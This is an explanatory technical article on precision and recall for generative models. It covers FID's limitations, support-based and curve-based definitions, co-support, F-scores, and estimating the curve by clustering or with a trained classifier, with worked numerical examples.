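# Precision and recall for generative models: definitions, estimation from samples, and sensitivity to sample size and sampling temperature

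## Comparing a model with data when only samples are available

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new items, such as images or text, that resemble real ones. Precision and recall measure how well it does this. Precision is the share of the model's output that is plausible as real data, and recall is the share of the real data that the model could have produced. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) borrowed the terms from the evaluation of classifiers in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*. Many later papers use "fidelity" or "quality" for precision and "diversity" or "coverage" for recall.

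Precision and recall compare two probability distributions. The reference distribution, P, is the one the model's makers want it to match, such as the distribution of all digits that people might write by hand. The learned distribution, Q, is the one the model draws from. We could compute the comparison directly if we had a usable formula for each, but nobody has one for P. We have only a finite set of examples, such as the scanned handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard benchmark.

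Tewari (2025) explains in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that whether Q has a usable formula depends on the kind of model. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce output that a second network cannot tell apart from real data, give samples but no probabilities. Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which decode random vectors into images, give only a lower bound on the probability of an item. The density of a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, is typically intractable. Normalizing flows and autoregressive models, including nearly all large language models, give exact probabilities, so the Q half of the comparison is available for them.

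Even then, the probabilities do not settle how good the samples are. The usual likelihood test averages the log-probability that the model gives to unseen real data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a mixture that draws from an excellent model p one time in a hundred and from white noise q the rest of the time. Its log-likelihood obeys

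$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100,$$

so it loses at most about 4.61 nats (units of natural logarithm) against the excellent model, while differences between models of 32-by-32-pixel images can run to thousands. A model can therefore produce rubbish 99% of the time and keep almost all of its likelihood. The opposite failure is just as easy to build: a lookup table of training images gives perfect-looking pictures and a poor likelihood on new ones. In practice, then, evaluators work from two sets of samples, N from P and M from Q, and try to infer how far the distributions behind them agree.

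### Why one score is not enough

The most common answer is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. To compute it, one passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and fits a multivariate Gaussian to each set of the resulting feature vectors. The score is the squared Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians, with means μ and covariance matrices Σ, so that lower is better and 0 is a perfect match:

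$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right).$$

Sajjadi and colleagues (2018) compared two GANs trained on MNIST whose FIDs were 32 and 29. One produced realistic digits but only some of the ten numerals, while the other seemed to cover all ten but produced them badly. Their FIDs were close, but few applications could use the two models interchangeably. A second pair showed the same contrast, and both models had an FID of 49. The researchers checked their impression of this pair with a separately trained digit classifier, whose average confidence was 96.7% on samples from the model that left numerals out and 88.6% on samples from the model with the full range.

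Part of the problem is that a distance is symmetric, meaning it has the same value when P and Q are swapped (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026, *The Fault in Our Metrics*). Swapping them turns missing data into spurious output and vice versa, so no symmetric score can distinguish the two faults. Sajjadi and colleagues demonstrated this using real photographs in place of a model's output. Their reference set contained five of the ten object classes in the CIFAR-10 image collection. A set with only four of those classes and a set with all five plus one class from outside the reference set had similar FIDs.

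*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compared four setups of StyleGAN, a generator of human faces. Two had almost the same FID, though one produced high-quality faces with limited variety and the other produced varied faces, practically all of which were broken.

Another weakness of FID is that it depends on the features only through their mean and covariance, which very different distributions can share. *What FID Hides* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers adjusted images of random noise until their feature statistics matched those of the reference set. The images still looked like noise, but their FID of 24.7 was better than that of real photographs. This was easier to achieve because each set held only 512 images instead of the usual 50,000, few enough that even real photographs scored badly.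 FID can also change with details that should not matter, such as the image resizing method and JPEG compression (*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, 2026).

FID is still the standard metric for image generators, but the best of them now get lower (better) scores than real images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for 50,000 real validation images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, measured against the ImageNet training set. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, and one that Yang and colleagues tuned directly on the Fréchet distance reached 0.72. Yet people in their preference test chose the real images more often than those of the strongest generator. The paper also reports precision and recall, so the MNIST comparison can be repeated with current generators. VAR-d30 and JiT-H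 both have an FID of 1.97, but VAR-d30 has precision 0.82 and recall 0.59, while JiT-H has precision 0.78 and recall 0.63. This difference is far smaller than the one in 2018, but FID does not show it. The real validation images have lower precision than either model, 0.75, and a recall of 0.66, so higher precision or recall does not by itself mean a closer match to the data.

### How these scores differ from a classifier's

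The names "precision" and "recall" can mislead readers who know them from classification. A spam filter's precision is the share of the messages it flags that are spam, and its recall is the share of all spam that it flags. Each message has a true label, and both fractions have the same numerator, the number of spam messages the filter caught. Generated images have no such labels, and no generated 7 is the right or wrong answer to a particular real 7. Precision is a fraction of Q and recall is a fraction of P, so in general their numerators differ. Precision counts generated items that fall among real ones, while recall counts real items that the model could have generated.

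Sajjadi and colleagues draw a precision-recall curve for a single generative model. Each point on it is a different way of dividing the same mismatch between model and data into lost precision and lost recall, whereas each point on a classifier's curve corresponds to a different threshold and so a different classifier. The next section gives the formal definitions.

Recall is also narrower than variety, because only variety that is likely under P adds to it. A model that emitted random strings of words would have very diverse output, but most of it would be unlikely under P. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to distinguish recall from scores such as entropy, which do not involve a reference distribution.

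### The basic terms in one picture

An **embedding** gives each image a position so that similar-looking images lie close together, as if they were laid out on a large table. In practice it is a neural network, and the position is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two coordinates. The real MNIST digits form ten clusters, one for each numeral, with empty space between them. Each cluster is a *mode* of P. The **support** of P is the set of outcomes to which P gives a probability above zero, which here is the whole area the clusters cover. An image's **nearest neighbour** is the other image closest to it. The distance between them is short in the middle of a cluster and long for a stray image at the edge, so it roughly indicates how far the cluster extends around each point.

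Now three models add their own images to the table. For simplicity, suppose each numeral makes up a tenth of P.

The first model draws flawless digits from 0 to 5 and nothing else. All its images land on heaps, so its precision is 1, but four heaps receive no images, so its recall is 0.6. This is **mode dropping**, a term that in wider use also covers producing some kinds of data too rarely.

Another model covers all ten heaps, but a quarter of its samples are scribbles that fall outside them. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.75. Sajjadi and colleagues call this fault "mode inventing."

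The last model draws almost the same upright 1 every time. This is **mode collapse**, which Heusel and colleagues describe as large masses of probability going to a few modes that cover only small regions. The model's precision is high, but its recall is well under 0.1 because it misses every other digit and most ways of writing a 1. Sajjadi and colleagues found mode collapse in two real GANs that both drew only 1s. One drew only straight strokes, while the other also drew tilted ones and had slightly higher recall. A digit classifier could not have told the two GANs apart, since every image from both was a 1.

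If a model draws a 9 only once in ten thousand images, the 9s are still inside the support of Q, so a recall that depends on support alone treats them as fully covered. Definitions of precision and recall differ mainly on whether that should count as success.

### From samples to scores in three steps

Nearly every estimator embeds the real and generated samples in a feature space, represents each set there, and measures how well the two representations agree. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh et al., 2020) describes this procedure in general form.

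The embedding is needed because distances between raw data points are a poor measure of similarity. Theis and colleagues cut a 28-by-28 window out of small photographs and then moved the window down and to the right. The pictures looked almost the same, but after a shift of two pixels the nearest neighbour could be a different photograph. A pretrained network reduces this problem by placing images with similar content near each other, though the choice of network also affects the scores. Embedding is not limited to images. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, reviewed six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores and found that all of them embed the data first. For most of the scores on tabular data, they used a simple rule that rescales the numerical columns and turns each category into its own column.

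When the distributions are continuous, a model has zero probability of reproducing a particular real point exactly, so counting exact matches between the real and generated samples would give zero. Comparing the two sets therefore requires a representation of each that extends beyond the sampled points. FID fits one Gaussian to each set. Sajjadi and colleagues pool the real and generated features, group them into 20 clusters, and represent each set by a histogram of how many of its points fall in each cluster. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues draw a ball around every point, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and take the union of each set's balls as its estimated support.

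The ball method computes precision as the fraction of generated points that fall inside the real set's balls, and recall as the fraction of real points that fall inside the generated set's balls. The histogram method instead measures the overlap between the two sets of bars.

Even with a sound definition, precision and recall can be misleading if the shapes of the distributions are represented poorly. Vashist and colleagues placed two sets of five points at the corners of two different pentagons with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. Precision and recall are also both 1.00 when the ball around each point reaches to its nearest neighbour, because the balls are wide enough to contain the other pentagon's corners. Using two scores instead of one clarifies which way a model failed, but it doesn't solve the problem of estimating shapes from scattered points.

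### Two practical difficulties

Sample size affects the result. For FID, *MIND* (2026) attributes this to the covariance matrix. Inception features have 2,048 dimensions, so a covariance estimate from 2,048 or fewer images is rank-deficient, meaning that it has no spread in some directions. Sample size still affects FID well above 2,048 images. Vashist and colleagues compared random subsets of ImageNet's training images with the full training set, and the FID was 4.13 with 10,000 images, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that such errors can alter comparisons between models even at practical sample sizes.

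Estimates of precision and recall also depend on sample size. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found only a weak effect and settled on 50,000 real and 50,000 generated samples. But in *PrITTI* (2025), a study of generated 3D street scenes, precision fell consistently as the researchers evaluated more samples. Even a perfect model may not score 1. When Naeem and colleagues drew the real and "generated" sets from the same distribution, precision and recall fell short of 1 by an amount that depended on the sample size and k. The supply of real data usually limits N, the number of real samples, but only computing time limits M, the number of generated samples. Räisä and colleagues therefore class M as a setting of the metric that the evaluator picks.

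The other difficulty is that one trained model has many learned distributions, because its users can change how it samples. Image generators often apply truncation, which restricts the random input to its most typical values, improving quality but reducing variety. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues truncated StyleGAN completely, precision was high and recall was zero. They also noted that papers at the time optimized FID with one version of a model, then almost always showed pictures from a truncated version, which often had a worse FID.

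For a language model, the corresponding setting is the sampling temperature t. It replaces the probability Q(x) of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) with one proportional to Q(x)^(1/t), so values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Verine and colleagues found that lowering the temperature can raise precision, but that raising it often reduces recall as well as precision, rather than increasing recall as one would expect, since much of the extra probability goes to tokens that break the rules of the language.

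## Precision and recall defined on two distributions

This section assumes that P and Q are fully known, so nothing has to be estimated. Two definitions of precision and recall are in use. The first gives two numbers that depend only on which outcomes are possible under P and Q, while the second gives a curve that also depends on how probable those outcomes are.

The two-number definition is

$$\text{precision} = Q(\operatorname{supp} P), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\operatorname{supp} Q).$$

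An item counts towards either score if the other distribution could have produced it, however rarely. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call this the classic definition, and *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) still uses it to check whether generators of faces and biographies serve men and women equally well.

Suppose every image is a 1, a 2, a 3 or a scribble, and that images of the same kind are interchangeable. The reference distribution is P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and the model's is Q = (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.2). A fifth of the model's output is scribbles, which never occur in the reference, so precision is 0.8. The model never generates a 3, and 3s make up a fifth of the reference, so recall is also 0.8. Neither score reflects that the model generates too many 1s and only a third as many 2s as the reference contains. A model with Q = (0.01, 0.79, 0, 0.2), which hardly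 ever generates a 1, would get the same two scores.

### The shared component

The surplus of 1s and the shortage of 2s are two sides of one error, and it is not obvious which score should pay for it. One can treat the extra 1s as noise and lower precision, or treat the missing 2s as poor coverage and lower recall. Sajjadi and colleagues decline to choose, and their definition admits every way of dividing the loss. For α and β between 0 (exclusive) and 1, Q has precision α at recall β with respect to P if there are distributions μ, ν_P and ν_Q such that

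$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_Q.$$

Here μ is a component that both distributions contain, ν_P is the part of P that the model misses, and ν_Q is the model's noise. The pairs (α, β) that satisfy the definition for some μ, together with (0, 0), form the attainable set. Its upper-right edge is the precision-recall curve.

In the example, μ = (5/6, 1/6, 0, 0) works with α = β = 0.6. The remaining 40% of P is then half 2s and half 3s, and the remaining 40% of Q is half 1s and half scribbles.

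Checking every possible μ would be hopeless, but a short argument removes μ from the problem. Since ν_P and ν_Q cannot be negative, the definition requires βμ(x) ≤ P(x) and αμ(x) ≤ Q(x) for every outcome x. These inequalities are also sufficient, because whatever remains of P and Q after subtracting the shared part can serve, once rescaled, as ν_P and ν_Q. Now fix the ratio λ = α/β. Writing α as λβ turns the second inequality into βμ(x) ≤ Q(x)/λ, so

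$$\beta\mu(x) \le \min\!\left(P(x), \frac{Q(x)}{\lambda}\right) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Summing over x gives an upper limit on β, since the probabilities in μ add up to 1. The limit is within reach: choose μ proportional to the right-hand side. The best attainable pair at ratio λ is therefore

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

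Varying λ from 0 to infinity traces the curve. Large values favour precision and small ones favour recall.

Sajjadi and colleagues proved this for a finite list of outcomes. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) extended it to arbitrary distributions, with an integral replacing the sum where P and Q have densities. Its definition allowed α or β to be 0. With β = 0, P places no restriction on μ, so one can take μ = Q and obtain precision 1 for any model, however poor. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) fixed this by requiring that μ give no probability to any event that has zero probability under P or Q.

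### The example worked through

| | 1s | 2s | 3s | scribbles | α (row sum) | β = α/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | | |
| min(λP, Q), λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| min(λP, Q), λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| min(λP, Q), λ = 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The curve passes through the (precision, recall) points (0.35, 0.7), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.4). For λ up to 1/3, recall stays at 0.8 while precision climbs to 0.27. Between 1/3 and 1.4, precision rises as α = 0.5λ + 0.1 and recall falls as β = 0.5 + 0.1/λ. Beyond 1.4, precision stays at 0.8 and recall keeps falling. The point (0.8, 0.4) lies on this last stretch, so the model can reach a recall of up to 0.57 at the same precision.

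Each stretch of the curve corresponds to a different fault. The scribbles cap precision at 0.8, the missing 3s cap recall at 0.8, and the wrong proportion of 1s to 2s bends the curve in between. Siry and colleagues show the same pattern with mixtures of Gaussians. A dropped mode keeps the curve from reaching full recall, an invented mode keeps it from reaching full precision, and a model that has the right modes in the wrong proportions can reach full precision or full recall but not both at once.

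The model from the previous section that draws flawless digits from 0 to 5 has only one of these faults, so its curve is a rectangle with its corner at precision 1 and recall 0.6. Now suppose that the model that draws a 9 once in ten thousand images is otherwise perfect and draws the other nine numerals equally often. Its support recall is 1, which does not reflect its failure to draw enough 9s. The curve does reflect this failure, because recall reaches 1 only at a precision of 0.001, and at precision 1 the recall is 0.90, almost exactly what it would be if the model never drew a 9.

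### Total variation and other properties

The smaller of two numbers a and b equals (a + b − |a − b|)/2. Applying this to each term of the sum gives

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda + 1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|\lambda P(x) - Q(x)\big|.$$

At λ = 1, the right-hand side is one minus half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. That half-sum is the total variation distance, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. So when precision equals recall, both equal one minus the total variation distance. In the example, the four absolute differences are 0.2 each, so the distance is 0.4 and the shared mass is 0.6.

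Total variation thus determines only one point on the curve. The model that draws only 0 to 5 and the model with the scribbles are both at distance 0.4 from their references, but only the first can reach precision 1.

Sajjadi and colleagues prove several further properties:

- **Equality.** The pair (1, 1) is attainable exactly when P = Q, because α = β = 1 forces both distributions to equal μ. The two support scores can both be 1 for very different distributions.
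- **Disjoint supports.** If P and Q have no outcome in common, only (0, 0) is attainable.
- **Duality.** Swapping P and Q swaps precision and recall, which reflects the curve in the diagonal.
- **Extremes.** The highest precision anywhere on the curve is Q(supp P), and the highest recall is P(supp Q).

The last property is that the support scores are the end values of the curve, which later papers write as α_∞ and β_0. When λ is very large, min(λP(x), Q(x)) equals Q(x) wherever P(x) is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the sum is Q(supp P). The curve may not have a point that attains both scores. In the example, no choice of μ gives (0.8, 0.8), so reporting them together makes the model look better than any single point on its curve does.

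### Precision as a classifier's error

Simon and colleagues found another route to the same curve. Imagine a judge who receives an image, drawn from P or from Q with equal chance, and has to call it real or generated. Let the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of real images that the judge calls generated, and the false negative rate (FNR) the share of generated images that pass as real. Then

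$$\alpha(\lambda) = \min_{\text{classifiers}} \big[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR}\big],$$

where the minimum runs over every possible rule for telling P from Q.

Consider one kind of image, x. If the rule calls it generated, it is wrong about every real image of that kind, which adds λP(x) to the total error. If the rule calls it real, it is wrong about every generated one, which adds Q(x). The better choice adds min(λP(x), Q(x)), and summing this over all kinds of image gives α(λ). Siry and colleagues prove that choosing between the two labels at random does not lower the error, since an average of two numbers is never below the smaller one.

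With four kinds of image there are sixteen possible rules. Six of them are enough to check the example:

| Called real | FPR | FNR | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3s | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2s and 3s | 0.5 | 0.1 | **0.35** | **0.6** | 1.1 |
| 1s and 3s | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1s, 2s and 3s | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** |
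| everything | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest totals are 0.35, 0.6 and 0.8, as before. The rules that achieve them are all likelihood-ratio tests, which classify an image as real when λP(x) is at least Q(x).

The rule that calls 1s and 3s real is a poor classifier, and at λ = 1 it gives 1 instead of 0.6. Simon and colleagues prove that any classifier other than the best one can only overestimate precision and recall. This bias matters when the classifier has to learn from samples.

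Siry and colleagues warn against confusing this curve with the judge's own precision-recall curve. At λ = 1, the best judge labels 2s and 3s as real. It detects half of the real images, so its recall is 0.5, and five in every six images it labels as real are real, so its precision is 0.83. But the point on the generative curve at the same λ is (0.6, 0.6).

### Why the two-number scores saturate

Dividing and multiplying by Q(x) puts the formula for α(λ) in a form that shows what happens at the extremes:

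$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>0} Q(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\lambda P(x)}{Q(x)}\right).$$

Each generated item counts for at most 1, and for less if it is much more common in Q than in P. As λ grows, this reduction shrinks, and in the limit every item with P(x) > 0 counts in full.

Let P be the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q be P shifted by some distance. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so P and Q have the same support. Support precision and support recall are therefore both 1, whether the shift is one standard deviation or a thousand.

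The curve does change with the shift. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.62 for a shift of one standard deviation, 0.13 for three and 0.003 for six. The end value α_∞ = 1 is correct, but with a shift of three, precision approaches it only where recall is close to 0. At a precision of 0.99, recall is about 0.00002.

Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, place the two definitions at opposite ends of a family based on Rényi divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another and have an adjustable order. At order zero, the divergence of P from Q is −log Q(supp P), which depends on P only through which outcomes are possible under it. At infinite order, the divergence depends on the largest ratio between the two distributions, and the best trade-offs reproduce the curve of Sajjadi and colleagues. They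 object that order zero counts every region with nonzero probability equally, and they sketch two plainly different distributions that would score almost perfectly.

Trimming the support is an option between using the bare support and computing a full curve. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) proposes alpha-precision, the share of generated items that fall in the smallest region holding a chosen fraction alpha of the reference distribution. Ordinary support precision is the case alpha = 1. For Gaussians three standard deviations apart, lowering alpha from 1 to 0.95 reduces the score from 1 to 0.15.

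Saturation also makes earlier test results look odd. Several papers tested their estimators on pairs of shifted Gaussians and counted it as a success when the scores fell as the shift grew. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) point out in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* that the quantities being estimated do not fall. In their view, the results look sensible because the estimators' errors hide the fact that these quantities do not depend on the shift.

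### Co-support, and whether the extremes are worth estimating

Another problem is that Q(supp P) does not always have a definite value. In probability theory, a support of P is any set that holds all of P's probability, so adding or removing a set of probability zero gives another support. Let P be a Gaussian and let Q be a model that always outputs the same point x. The whole space and the whole space without x are both supports of P, but the first gives precision 1 and the second gives precision 0.

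Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, replace the support with the co-support, which the 2024 paper had introduced. A set A is a co-support of P and Q if it meets two conditions: P and Q share no probability outside A, and any part of A that has probability zero under one of them also has probability zero under the other. There can be many such sets, but all of them have the same probability under Q, and

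$$\alpha_\infty = Q(\operatorname{cosupp}(P, Q)).$$

For the model that always outputs x, the co-support is empty and precision is 0. This agrees with the rest of the curve, which consists only of the origin. In the digit example, the co-support consists of the 1s and 2s, and both scores are still 0.8. The correction matters only when the model concentrates its output on something that has zero probability under P, even though P is spread all around it.

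Using the co-support does not prevent saturation, since two shifted Gaussians have the whole line as their co-support and still score 1. Sykes and colleagues give the example of a reference distribution of white-noise images and a model that always produces the same picture of a dog. The corrected formula gives a precision of 0, but adding even very faint Gaussian noise to the picture raises it to 1, although the output looks nothing like a typical sample of white noise. They conclude that the extremes are poor targets for estimation. Besides being uninformative, the extremes are the hardest part of the curve to estimate, because they depend on the far tails of P and Q, where samples are scarcest.

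The true extremes can also both be 0. Simon and colleagues argued in 2019 that even the best image generators left artifacts, so the real and generated distributions did not overlap in raw pixels and the true curve was just the origin. They took this as a reason to compare images in a feature space that ignores such details. The true extremes can thus be 1 or 0 for reasons that have little to do with how good the model is.

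If two numbers are needed, Sykes and colleagues suggest taking them from elsewhere on the curve. One option is to report the highest precision at 5% recall and the highest recall at 5% precision. For Gaussians one standard deviation apart, the precision at 5% recall is still 0.998, but for a shift of three it drops to 0.29. In the digit example, where the model really has invented a mode, it is 0.8, the same as the support score. Another option is the point where a line from the origin cuts the area under the curve in half, which also responds to modes in the wrong proportions. The area alone is less useful because a curve and its mirror image have the same area, so it cannot distinguish lost precision from lost recall.

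### The case for two plain numbers

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues knew of the curve in 2019 but argued that the classic definition was enough to separate quality from coverage. They objected, among other things, that a curve doesn't determine which of its values to use. The summaries above only partly solve this problem, because someone still has to choose 5% or some other figure.

They also appealed to earlier work on mode collapse, which considered the pair of probabilities P(A) and Q(A) for every set A of outcomes. The support scores correspond to the extreme cases in that analysis. In the digit example, the largest P(A) for a set that the model never generates is 0.2, from the 3s, which is one minus the recall. The smallest Q(A) for a set that contains all the real data is 0.8, which is the precision. This gives the two scores a clear meaning, but it does not favour them over the whole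 precision-recall curve, of which they are the ends, because Siry and colleagues later showed that the curve and the boundary of all such pairs determine each other.

Their stronger defence is that they recommended reporting the two numbers together with a score that depends on density, such as FID. This combination detects the difference between the shifted Gaussians, since at a shift of three standard deviations the support scores are both 1 but the Fréchet distance is 9. However, it can't assign the discrepancy to precision or recall, which was the purpose of the curve.

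Researchers still disagree about what precision should mean for a model that repeats itself. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues objected that methods based on relative densities wrongly report low precision when a model packs many samples close together, as a heavily truncated StyleGAN does. Sykes and colleagues consider a precision of 0 correct for a generator that has collapsed to a single image. The example of the dog among white noise does not settle the disagreement, because that picture is unlike the reference data, whereas a single realistic face is plausible however often the model repeats it. Someone judging pictures one at a time would want to tell these two models apart. The curve gives both a precision of 0, and the support score can give both 1, so neither measure separates them.

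## Estimating the whole curve

Computing α(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) requires the probability of every outcome under both distributions, which samples do not provide. One approach is to group nearby samples and count the real and generated ones in each group. The other is to use the samples to build a classifier that tells real items from generated ones, because α(λ) is the minimum of λ·FPR + FNR over all such classifiers.

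Few people report the whole curve. Sykes and colleagues noted in 2024 that the methods that followed Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate only the curve's two ends.

### Clustering

Sajjadi and colleagues start with embedded real and generated samples. They then

1. pool the two sets and sort the points into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places 20 centres and assigns each point to the nearest one;
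2. work out what share of each set falls in each cluster, which gives two histograms;
3. treat the clusters as the outcomes x, and compute α(λ) and β(λ) from the histograms for many values of λ;
4. repeat the procedure several times and average the curves, because k-means starts from random centres.

On a plot with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, λ is the slope of a line from the origin. Sajjadi and colleagues space these lines at equal angles so that the points cover the precision and recall ends of the curve equally well. Google's *prd_score.py* (2018), the code for the method, uses 1,001 angles and ten runs by default. Nearly all the computing time goes on the embedding and k-means, since the third step is only 1,001 sums of 20 terms. The code stops with an error if the two sets differ in size, because the larger set would have more influence on the clusters.

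To test the method, Sajjadi and colleagues returned to their CIFAR-10 comparison, with five classes as the reference and real photographs as the "model", and varied the number of classes in the "model" from one to ten. The true curve is a rectangle, with its corner at precision 1 and recall 0.8 for four classes, and at precision 0.83 and recall 1 for six. As expected, estimated recall rose until the fifth class was added, and estimated precision fell from the sixth onwards. The test also worked on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. For text, they embedded MultiNLI sentences on five topics with a language network and found that recall grew as the "model" covered more topics.

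The curves also separated the two MNIST GANs that shared an FID of 49. The GAN that left out numerals had higher precision at recalls below about 0.6, and the GAN that drew all ten badly had higher precision above that.

All of these cases have only a few classes, which differ greatly from each other. With more complicated data, the cluster boundaries start to matter. The method ignores where samples fall within a cluster, so it counts real and generated samples as overlapping even if they sit at opposite ends. Merging outcomes into a cluster can never reduce the sum of the minima, so coarse clusters push the curve up.

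Simon and colleagues showed that clustering can badly misestimate the curve. They built P and Q from 80 ImageNet classes each and varied the share of classes that the two had in common. The true curve is a rectangle with precision and recall both equal to that share. Twenty clusters are too few to separate so many classes, so the estimated curves were far too high. Using more clusters did not always help. In another test, the reference was about 60% women's faces and 40% men's, and the stand-in for the model produced only women's faces. Precision should therefore stay at 1 up to a recall of 0.6 and then drop straight to 0, but the estimated curve sloped down gradually for every number of clusters they tried.

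A two-cluster example shows where the slope comes from. One cluster contains 90% of the women and 10% of the men, and the other contains everyone else. The reference has 58% of its faces in the first cluster and the model has 90%. The estimated curve reaches precision 1 at recall 0.64, which is nearly right, but it also reaches recall 1 at precision 0.24, even though the model never generates a man.

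Chance differences between the histograms lower the curve. With 1,000 samples per set and 20 equally large clusters, a perfect model would score about 0.92 at λ = 1 instead of 1. So a clustering curve can be too high or too low, and nothing in the output shows which. Also, k-means runs on the pooled real and generated data, so curves for different models are based on different bins.

### The F-scores

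To compare hundreds of models, Sajjadi and colleagues reduced each curve to two numbers. For a weight b, they took the highest value along the curve of

$$F_b = (1 + b^2)\,\frac{\alpha\beta}{b^2\alpha + \beta}.$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. With b = 8, recall has 64 times the weight of precision, so F₈ serves as a recall score. With b = 1/8 the weights swap, and F₁/₈ serves as a precision score. The model that draws flawless digits from 0 to 5 has its corner at precision 1 and recall 0.6, which gives F₈ = 0.60 and F₁/₈ = 0.99. The formula in the 2025 paper by Sykes and colleagues has the weights the other way round, so a large b there favours precision.

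The F-scores saturate less than the end values of the curve. For two Gaussians three standard deviations apart, both end values are 1, but both F-scores are 0.34. The F-scores detect wrong proportions poorly, though, because each depends on a single point of the curve. If the reference has two equally common kinds of item and the model produces the first kind nine times out of ten, F₁/₈ is still 0.99 and F₈ is still 0.94.

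Sajjadi and colleagues computed the scores for seven types of GAN and a VAE, with 100 settings of each. On Fashion-MNIST, the VAEs generally had lower precision or higher recall than the GANs, or both, which matched the common belief that VAEs blur their images but drop fewer modes. They also checked the scores against a classifier trained on labelled MNIST digits. Across the models, F₁/₈ had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the classifier's uncertainty about individual images, and F₈ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how widely the classifier's labels spread over the ten digits.

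This method does not detect copying. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that a model that reproduces its whole training set gets near-perfect F-scores, since its histogram matches the reference. FID and the nearest-neighbour balls also fail to detect copying.

### A trained classifier

Simon and colleagues replaced the clusters with a classifier. They pair each real sample with a generated one and flip a coin to decide which of the two goes into the training set and which into the test set. They train the classifier to score how real each sample looks. They then try every score in the test set as a cut-off, and record the share of real samples below it (the FPR) and the share of generated samples at or above it (the FNR). For each λ, the estimated precision is the smallest value of λ·FPR + FNR among all the cut-offs, and the estimated recall is that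 precision divided by λ.

For example, suppose one cut-off has an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.30, and a more lenient one has 0.02 and 0.45. At λ = 1 their totals are 0.40 and 0.47. The first is lower, so the curve passes through precision 0.40 and recall 0.40. At λ = 2, mistakes on real images count twice, and the totals become 0.50 and 0.49. The lenient cut-off now has the lower total, which gives a point at precision 0.49 and recall 0.245.

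In principle, each λ has its own best classifier. Training a separate network for each of 1,001 values of λ, for every model under comparison, would take a great deal of computation. Sykes and colleagues describe the 2019 method this way and give the computation required as a reason to look for another. But the algorithm Simon and colleagues published trains one classifier and only changes its cut-off for each λ. This shortcut is exact if the classifier's scores rank items in the order of the true ratio P(x)/Q(x), since every best rule is a cut-off on that ratio. If the classifier ranks items well in one region and badly in another, no choice of cut-off corrects the ranking.

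The classifier combined ten linear classifiers, each trained separately on Inception features for 50 epochs, and used their median output as the score. It takes about as long as clustering. On the CIFAR-10 test it was slightly more accurate than clustering near the corners, and its errors were nearly always overestimates, as the theory predicts for an imperfect classifier. It also reproduced the sharp drop at a recall of 0.6 in the test with women's faces.

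The two methods disagreed on BigGAN, an image generator that was among the best of 2019. On images from 40 ImageNet classes, the generated and real images looked very similar under clustering, but the classifier separated them easily. Simon and colleagues left the question open, but suspected that 20 clusters were too few for 40 classes and that the classifier was detecting a lack of variety within each class.

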